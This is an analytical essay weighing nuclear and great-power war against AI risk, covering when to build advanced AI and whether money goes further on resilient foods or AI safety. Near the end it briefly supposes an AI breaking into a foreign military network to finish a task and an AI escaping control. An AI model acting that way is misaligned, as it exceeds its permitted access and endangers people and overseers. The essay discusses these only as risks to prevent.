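Here *w* is the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, and *k* is the fraction by which AI risk falls each year. The table uses Binder's example value of 10 percent for *k* and counts only war in *w*. The second to fourth rows use Hellman's estimate of a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, and the last uses the top of his range.

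| Assumption about war | Existential risk per year | Build when AI risk falls to | Wait if AI risk is now 50% | Wait if AI risk is now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 0.001% | 0.01% | 85 years | 69 years |
| 1% a year, 5% of wars without recovery | 0.05% | 0.5% | 46 years | 30 years |
| 1% a year, 30% without recovery | 0.3% | 2.9% | 28 years | 12 years |
| 1% a year, no recovery ever | 1% | 9% | 17 years | 1 year |
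| 3% a year, no recovery ever | 3% | 23% | 8 years | None |

If AI risk is now 10 percent, building at once becomes better than waiting when the existential risk from war exceeds about 1.1 percent a year. Hellman's estimate of the likelihood of nuclear war falls slightly short of that threshold, even if practically every nuclear war would ruin the future permanently. A high probability of war therefore supports building AI sooner only if recovery from war is also very unlikely.

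But this depends heavily on how fast safety work progresses. If AI risk fell by only a hundredth each year, the danger of war would favor building sooner once existential risk from war exceeded about 0.11 percent a year. At Hellman's rate, the risk reaches that level if 11 percent of wars are never followed by recovery, which is only slightly more pessimistic than MacAskill's estimate. So two people who agree about war can still disagree about timing if one expects more from alignment research.

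Governments may also use a different *w* from the rest of humanity. If the existential risk from everything else is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until AI risk falls to about 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would build once AI risk falls to 9 percent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a system look safe enough to a frightened government while it is much too dangerous for everyone else.

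McAleese thinks other new technologies are a better reason than war to build advanced AI sooner. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 percent this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percent a year, or 80 times the annual risk implied by Ord's figure for nuclear war. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people deal with these dangers, whereas if it came last, they would have to survive all of them and then AI as well.

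That is still much less than one point a year. Hurrying also leaves less time for alignment, so McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This would make technologies arrive in the right order without rushing AI, but it requires a lot of international cooperation, which a war would make harder.

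### Macias's gamble and Wagner's decade

Macias sees two ways out of the nuclear danger. One is gradual progress like that made after 1991, which Macias no longer trusts. The other is a superhuman AI, which could propose better policies than any person, predict their results better, and have no nation or faction of its own to favour. Macias therefore wants people to "recklessly gamble for resurrection" and says that anyone who supports a ban on AGI should at least propose another way out.

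Macias's list of technologies includes other ways to reduce the danger from war. Cheap rockets might make missile defences possible, decentralised manufacturing would leave fewer tempting targets, and synthetic food could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. Missile defences might provoke a rival, but synthetic food looks useful whatever one thinks about AI. It would make recovery after a war more likely, and so make waiting for safer AI less risky.

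Jackson Wagner replied that a decade of alignment research would be worth an extra decade of nuclear risk. Wagner used a 0.5 percent annual chance of nuclear war, which comes to about 5 percent over ten years. If civilization never recovers from 5 percent of such wars, the extra decade adds only about 0.25 percentage points of existential risk, and ten years of serious research could plausibly reduce AI risk by more than that. But if the collapse after a nuclear war is three-quarters as bad as extinction, the extra decade is as bad as adding nearly 4 percentage points of extinction risk, and the case for delay is much less clear.

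As an alternative, Wagner suggested experimenting with better institutions, such as new voting systems or governments that rely partly on prediction markets, but admitted that these might come too late if AI arrives soon.

### Would advanced AI make peace?

The case for building advanced AI sooner rests on the assumption that it would end wars, but Macias says little about how. Macias expects countries that follow an AI's advice to gain a decisive advantage over those that don't. But rivals would fear such an advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI advances could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely.

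*International security*, a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how this could happen without superintelligence. In the example, AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold by 2030, so by 2040 the science has advanced about as far as it otherwise would have in a century. The United States is still building submarines that it expects will keep its nuclear missiles hidden for decades. The example is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows that AI could make a country's deterrent obsolete faster than the country could replace it.

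Greater wealth wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger of war. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called Carl observed that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they become.

AI could also help keep the peace, for instance by verifying arms control agreements. But if advanced AI were equally likely to end the danger of war or to double it, the expected risk of war would be the same with or without it, and the danger of war would be no reason to build it sooner.

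AI might also end wars by letting one state or one AI system defeat everyone else. That would stop the yearly risk of war from accumulating, but it could lead to the permanent dictatorship that worries MacAskill. So the case for building AI sooner depends on AI being fairly likely to bring peace on decent terms.

### Does going faster add danger?

A more general argument for speed doesn't rely on AI making peace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if technology advances faster in every sector, people spend less time at each dangerous stage. They also become rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In a later abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily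 be high".

The answer depends a lot on whether haste makes each step more dangerous. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing the same risky experiments earlier leaves the total transition risk unchanged. But if the danger rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments per year, speed increases that total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace humanity would face 8 points of transition risk and 2 points of state risk before reaching safety. Suppose also that the yearly danger from experiments grows with the square of the pace. Going twice as fast would double the transition risk to 16 points and halve the state risk to 1. Going half as fast would make each risk 4 points, for a total of 8, the lowest possible. If the original figures were reversed, going twice as fast would be best.

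An AI race probably makes each step more dangerous. The argument is also about speeding up technology as a whole, including the technology that makes people safer, which is quite different from speeding up AI while alignment research continues at its old pace.

### If only people alive today count

The calculations so far concern humanity's long-term future, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would increase people's life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

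Bostrom compares the decision about when to build advanced AI to the one facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient will die without it, but might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on superintelligence making people's lives enormously longer. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

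Bostrom's formula for the best delay gives about nine years if AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months, and at 10 percent there is no reason to wait. In the earlier table, similar assumptions about AI gave a wait of 46 years for someone who accepted Hellman's figure and thought there would be no recovery from 5 percent of wars. Bostrom's delays are shorter because he counts deaths from ageing and disease, which he represents as a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year.

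War makes little difference to this calculation. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 84 percent of people shortens the nine-year delay to about seven. If only people alive today count, the main reason to build advanced AI sooner is ageing.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He had planned to analyse existential risk too, but explained in a preface that he had left this for future work, which might never get done. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

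Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly, then pausing before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Researchers could learn much more from studying the real system than its weaker predecessors, so the pause might need to last only months or a few years.

This pause would come at a very dangerous moment for relations between states. Bostrom thinks that systems close to AGI could raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war, and he treats the danger of such harms as a reason to keep the pause short. A company or country could safely pause for as long as its lead over competitors lasted, but he notes that leads are currently only a few months. A pause with an exemption for national security might move the work into the military. An international pause could cause a conflict if one country accused another of cheating. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to stop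 large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Why both priorities need a safer future

People usually argue that surviving whichever danger comes first would be enormously valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*, whose simple model of the future's value appeared in the first section.

Suppose people in that model can reduce the risk only in their own century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. Removing it completely is worth just one century. This is because a higher risk gives people more to prevent now but makes a long future less likely, and these two effects cancel exactly.

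The value of reducing risk can be much larger only if the danger is temporary. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like our own, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
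| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the future to be safer and doubts all of them. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner argues, but Thorstad answers that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments may spend too little. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

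He discusses AI only in a footnote. In the comments on a summary by Riley Harris, one reader called this very unsatisfactory, saying that AGI is the main reason most people expect the danger to end. Another defended the choice, saying that a paper should be about one thing and that the idea of an aligned AI fixing everything was "severely unproven". That reader later agreed that AI deserved more than a footnote.

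Whether these dangers eventually decline matters to both sides of the dispute. If the danger of war never declines, preventing a war this century mainly means that people may be destroyed by one in a later century instead. Similarly, getting safely through the arrival of AI is worth much less if somebody can build another dangerous system every few decades. Macias expects safer times because he thinks AI will bring peace, but this is the least certain part of the case for building it sooner.

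Thorstad's result affects how much weight the long-term future should get relative to the interests of people alive now. If the future is worth only a few centuries like this one, the 170,000 people who die every day count for more, and Bostrom's reasons for a shorter delay become harder to dismiss. The result doesn't change the rule for delay when only the long-term future counts, because AI and war threaten the same future and its value cancels out.

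## Where should the next dollar and the next career go?

Governments and companies will decide when to build advanced AI. Most other people can only choose where to give money and what to work on. The best choice depends on how much an extra dollar or an extra person would reduce each risk, so it isn't necessarily the larger risk.

Extra effort usually achieves less as a field grows, because the first people to arrive take the easiest opportunities. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of effort removes about the same amount of risk. The value of an extra dollar or person is then roughly proportional to:

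size of the risk × share removed by doubling the effort ÷ effort so far

80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people, mostly in the US government, work on the issues that matter most for great-power war. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, it estimates that around 1,000 work on AI alignment and control. If war were twice as large a risk as AI, and doubling the workforce removed the same share of either risk, an extra person would still achieve about 6.5 times as much by working on AI.

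That compares whole fields, but someone who worries about war can choose a part of the problem that hardly anybody works on, such as how to feed the survivors.

### Feeding people without sunlight

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending on AI safety with spending on "resilient foods", which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Examples include mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, protein from bacteria that eat natural gas, seaweed, and crops in simple tropical greenhouses. The team argues that such foods could supply everyone's calories several times over.

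Storing enough food for five to ten years would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime. The team instead proposes spending roughly $100 million before any war on research, pilot plants and plans. If the sun then dimmed, countries with working industry would convert their existing factories. For example, a factory that turns natural gas into fish feed could make food for people.

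### How the model works

The team built two versions of its model. In the first, many of the inputs come from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, who also ran the 2008 survey of conference participants, chose the inputs for the second. These are the averages for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
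|---|---|---|
| Chance of war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future's value lost if it happens | 42% (range 1 to 90%) | 7% (range 5 to 10%) |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the preparation | $100 million | $40 million |

The survey version counts only wars that start by mistake, and neither version includes wars with China. Even so, 0.6 percent a year is more than double the rate implied by the nuclear experts' forecast for a war that kills ten million people.

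For AI, the team adapted a model from Oxford. It gives AI about a 5.4 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their total work would prevent 3 percent of the bad outcomes. A new researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually brings others into the field, for a total of 2.3 people.

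The averages are enough to work out the main comparison by hand. For food, in the survey version:

0.6% × 20 years × 42% × 30% = 1.5% of the future's value for $100 million

For AI, each new researcher saves:

5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 = 0.001% of the future's value

The 1.4 accounts for the first extra researcher achieving more than the average one. At $6 million each, $100 million pays for about 17 researchers, who save 0.017 percent. By this estimate, food is nearly 90 times better.

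Sandberg's inputs give almost the same value for food, about 1.3 percent per $100 million, but for different reasons. He thinks a nuclear war would do much less lasting damage, but he also thinks the preparation would cost less and stay useful nearly four times as long.

The published advantage is smaller than 90, probably in large part because the team drew 32,000 random samples from the full range of each input. In some samples very few people are working on AI safety, which makes one more researcher enormously valuable. The published results also include smaller food crises.

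| Dollar spent on food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | 400 times better than AI safety (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average one | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The next dollar does the most good because people had spent less than $1 million on the problem, leaving the easiest work still to do. The published abstract leads with figures of 84 and 98 percent, down from 86 and 99 percent in the preprint's.

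These percentages are the share of samples in which food beat AI safety, so they can't be more reliable than the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues say that doubts about the model and the theory behind it significantly reduce their overall confidence.

### How much of the future would a nuclear war cost?

The survey respondents' answer of 42 percent is very high. Combined with a 0.6 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, it implies an expected loss of about 25 percent of the future's value per century. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next hundred years at around 0.01 percent. The survey also asked about worse values and later catastrophes, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a 2,500-fold gap.

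The next table keeps the survey version's other averages and changes only this loss.

| Estimate | Future value lost to war per century | Better use of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Survey version | 25% | Food, by 87 times |
| Sandberg's version | 3.5% | Food, by 12 times |
| 80,000 Hours, top of its range for all war | 2% | Food, by 7 times |
| No recovery after 5% of severe food shortages | 0.25% | AI safety, by 1.2 times |
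| 80,000 Hours, direct nuclear risk | 0.01% | AI safety, by 29 times |

Food and AI safety are equally good uses if war reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.3 percent per century. This is close to the 0.25 percent ceiling on permanent collapse implied by Grilo's and MacAskill's figures. Someone who uses that ceiling and adds anything for the danger of a worse-governed world should find food at least about as good as AI safety, but someone who counts only extinction should prefer AI safety by a wide margin.

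Smaller food crises are harder to take seriously as a long-term danger. The survey respondents thought that a sudden 10 percent drop in the world's harvest would reduce the future's value by 13 percent, and the team put the chance of such a drop at 3 percent a year. Protection against these crises accounts for about half the value of resilient foods in the survey version. But the example in the survey question was the eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, and it is hard to see what lasting harm that did to humanity's prospects. Sandberg's figure of 0.03 percent seems much closer to the truth.

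These crises matter more to people who care about those alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing for a 10 percent shortfall would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each. They estimate a cost of $16 to $12,000 per life for AI safety, and cite GiveWell's range of $900 to $7,000 for global health charities.

### What the reviewers said

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked three specialists to evaluate the study, and they scored it 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the lowest score. Bates admired the paper's ambition but thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this study.

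Bates's most damaging criticism concerns the survey. The team invited 32 researchers and eight responded, including two of the paper's authors. Four of the eight were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that works on resilient foods and could receive some of the money. Three of the paper's four authors also have ties to ALLFED. The second version isn't much of an independent check, because it amounts to a survey of one person, Sandberg, who is also an author. The team replied that it had not shown him the first version's inputs.

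Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who disclosed a friendship with Sandberg, was less concerned about the conflict of interest. He argued that anyone who knows a neglected subject well enough to write such a paper will nearly always have a stake in it. That is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it doesn't make the 42 percent any more reliable. The team could have rerun the model without ALLFED's answers.

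Bates also thought the cost estimate was far too low, calling it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40 percent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate leaves out raw materials, and the plan relies on supply chains surviving. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed in their *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023) that the figure was probably low and said they had since raised it. They had left out post-disaster spending because they expected preparation to make it much lower than the cost of stored food.

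If food preparedness really costs $1 billion, war would have to reduce the value of the future by about 3 percent per century for spending on preparedness to do as much good as spending on AI safety. Sandberg's estimate of the loss would be just high enough, but 80,000 Hours' would be too low.

Another dispute is about the value of the first dollars. Bates reasoned that if $86 million buys an invention, the first $85 million buys nothing. The authors answered that the work consists of separate pieces, and that cheap early research had already shown which foods to concentrate on. They seem right, since a government that merely knew which foods to try would be better off in a nuclear winter than one that didn't. But this falls well short of showing that the next dollar spent on this work is 400 times better than one spent on AI safety.

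The team had tested how many of its inputs would have to be pessimistic to reverse the result. Three inputs had to be at the pessimistic end of their ranges in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's version. Bates objected that the true values might lie outside those ranges. In the last row of the table above, for example, changing one loss is enough to put AI safety well ahead.

Anca Hanea, a risk analysis expert who gave the highest score, asked whether the nuclear and AI parts of the model were independent. The reply was that they weren't, and that the two dangers were expected to interact in "a myriad of ways", but that modelling these would have needed a much longer paper.

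A backup food supply might also make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. The team estimated this effect from the 1980s, when the discovery of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold. Arsenals then shrank by about 20 percent, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10 percent. On that evidence, this effect would cancel only about 1 percent of a food plan's benefit. The reasoning is crude, but it seems right that a leader deciding whether to launch wouldn't be thinking about backup food.

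According to ALLFED's summary, the result suggests that resilient foods should be a top priority. The researchers were more modest in their reply to the reviewers. They said they had chosen AI safety for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods rather than take it from AI safety.

### Preparing to lose electricity

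A year earlier, the same team had made a similar comparison for disasters that stop industry rather than block the sun. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) covers solar storms, cyberattacks, severe pandemics and nuclear explosions high above the ground. Without electricity, there would soon be little fuel or fertiliser, and stored food would last only a few months.

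Under the plan, ten large shortwave radio stations could send instructions to 4,000 receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer, for about $5 million. About 80 percent of the world's people would live within a day's walk of a receiver. The instructions would explain how to make water safe, build wood stoves and farm tools, and convert a car so that a horse or an ox could pull it. Testing and government planning would bring the total cost to between $30 million and $50 million.

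| Dollar spent on preparation | Version using a conference poll | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | 5,000 times better than AI safety (over 99% confidence) | 20 times (99%) |
| The last one | 20 times (88%) | 0.05 times (50%) |

In the bottom right cell, the last dollar does better than AI safety in half the samples but is worth only a twentieth as much on average, because AI safety is extraordinarily valuable in a few samples that dominate the average. A donor who wants to be right more often than not would be indifferent between the two, while one who wants to save as much of the future as possible in expectation would choose AI safety.

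The poll deserves even less weight than the food survey because the team conducted it at an effective altruism conference in 2018, right after a presentation on the subject.

Both studies assume that AI safety will receive $3 billion anyway and consider where to put additional money. The electricity study also rates AI as the more important risk. So even a reader who accepted all its results would give AI safety 60 to 100 times as much money in total as preparation for losing electricity. The studies support spending a modest sum on neglected precautions, and that conclusion holds despite most of the criticism.

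### What has changed since 2022

When Denkenberger and colleagues wrote, AI safety received about $10 million a year, though donors had pledged more than $1 billion. The field has since grown to about 1,000 people working on alignment and control, already twice the number projected in the model for when dangerous AI arrives. This halves the value of adding one more person.

Other changes favour AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says that AGI could arrive by 2030. A superintelligence that went well would give people far better ways to survive a nuclear winter, and one that went badly would make the food plans irrelevant. Either way, the plans might be useful for only about five years. That would divide their value by 4 in the survey version and by 15 in Sandberg's, which used a 75-year horizon.

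Suppose food preparation stays useful for five years, 1,000 people work on AI safety, and the existential risk from AI is 10 percent. Food and AI safety are then equally good if the loss from war is about 1.1 percent of the future per century, compared with 0.3 percent before. On the original cost estimate, food is still better with Sandberg's figure. With the ceiling on permanent collapse, AI safety goes from 1.2 times as good as food to about 4 times as good. If the approach of AGI makes nuclear war more likely, as it well might, the comparison becomes more favourable to food again.

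Short timelines are also a reason to spend sooner, because preparation that will matter for only five years is worth much less if it takes four years to begin.

### What 80,000 Hours and other funders have chosen

80,000 Hours puts the chance that a war this century seriously damages the long-term future at between 0.05 and 2 percent. This range is wider than Clare's estimate for extinction-level war because it also covers wars that leave the world permanently worse off. A 2 percent chance would make war a very large existential risk, but 80,000 Hours still ranks other problems higher. Great-power conflict is fifth on the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January, after power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and a group of emerging challenges, most of them related to AI.

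In June 2025, 80,000 Hours merged its entry on nuclear weapons into the one on great-power conflict, because nuclear weapons account for much of the danger in the worst wars. In the same update, it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. It thought power grabs might need additional people even more than AI takeover did, because so few people were working on them.

War ranks low mostly because it is hard to prevent. Reducing tension between the powers would lower all five of the risks that Clare adds up for a great-power war, from conventional fighting to weapons not yet invented. But he guesses that reducing the chance of war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing one specific risk by the same amount. Lowering five risks at a tenth of the rate would do half as much good, so he advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three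 times more effective at preventing war.

This calculation treats the five risks as equal, but they may not be. If rivalry adds a percentage point to the risk from AI, as in the invented example from the first section, reducing rivalry is worth far more than Clare's arithmetic implies. Clare calls the calculation very rough and says it could easily be wrong.

The ranking may also be going out of date. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on the transition to AGI and stopped investigating unrelated problems, and it warns that its views on those problems may not stay current. Great-power conflict still gets some attention because it overlaps with AI, but its rank reflects what 80,000 Hours has chosen to study as well as its judgement about war.

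Governments provide the vast majority of the money for nuclear security. Estimates of total annual spending, adjusted for how well it targets the problem, range from about $1 billion to several billion. Philanthropists give only around $30 million a year.

Whether nuclear security counts as neglected therefore depends on what private money can do. An extra $3 million is negligible if it pays for the same work as a government programme. But it increases the funding of a very small field by a tenth if it pays for something governments can't easily do, such as unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts when their leaders aren't speaking. Donors who fund nuclear work probably do best with projects like these talks.

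Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has looked for projects like these. 80,000 Hours recommends Founders Pledge reports including one by Clare on great-power conflict and two by Christian Ruhl, one on military AI and the other on crisis hotlines.

Denkenberger and colleagues add that most nuclear security money goes to preventing a war rather than limiting its effects or helping people recover. The most neglected of these three defences is often the cheapest to improve.

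### Measures that help with more than one danger

Some work is valuable whichever danger is larger, and a person who can't decide between them might start there.

| Measure | Why it helps if war is the main danger | Why it helps if AI is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Leaders can explain an accident before the other side retaliates | A government can explain that an AI system acted without orders |
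| Keeping launch decisions with people | A person can question a false alarm | An AI that escapes control can't simply order a launch |
| Experts on both the US and China | They help each government to read the other correctly, especially over Taiwan | Limits on AI will need negotiators who understand both sides |
| Tighter control of biological weapons | Countries at war have fewer ways to kill isolated survivors | AI systems, and people misusing them, have fewer ways to kill everyone |
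| Resilient foods | More people survive, and recovery is likelier | Waiting for safer AI becomes less dangerous |

All five also appeal to someone who thinks war matters mainly because it makes other catastrophes more likely. Someone who sees rivalry as the root cause would find hotlines and expertise most attractive, because the other three limit the damage from rivalry without reducing it.

The Moscow–Washington hotline is the best-known example. The two governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because of the strategist Thomas Schelling's research on crisis communication. During the crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after a navigation error near the North Pole. Both sides sent up fighters, and the American ones carried nuclear weapons. Khrushchev demanded to know whether the flight was a provocation. An AI system that broke into another country's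 military network to finish a task could cause similar confusion, and the break-ins of 2026 make this plausible.

A hotline only works if the other side answers and believes what it hears, which is partly why experts on both countries matter. Unofficial meetings between Soviet and American specialists contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. 80,000 Hours especially wants people who know foreign policy as well as AI or biological weapons, whom it calls "sorely needed".

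Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches is cheap, and several nuclear states have already promised to do it. The remaining work is mainly to make those promises credible and to persuade the other nuclear states to make them.

People who disagree about the main source of AI risk can also disagree about export controls on AI chips. Someone who fears that China will build dangerous AI first may see the controls as a way to slow China down, while someone who thinks rivalry is the underlying problem may see them as another reason for China to feel threatened and to race. Research on the effects of these controls would be useful to both.

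In choosing a career, personal fit often matters more than how the problems rank. 80,000 Hours thinks someone may have 100 times more impact in a job that suits them better, which would outweigh nearly every difference between war and AI discussed so far. A diplomat who speaks Mandarin and has spent ten years on arms control would probably waste most of that expertise by retraining as a machine learning researcher. A student who is good at mathematics and has no strong interest in foreign policy has much less reason to work on preventing war.
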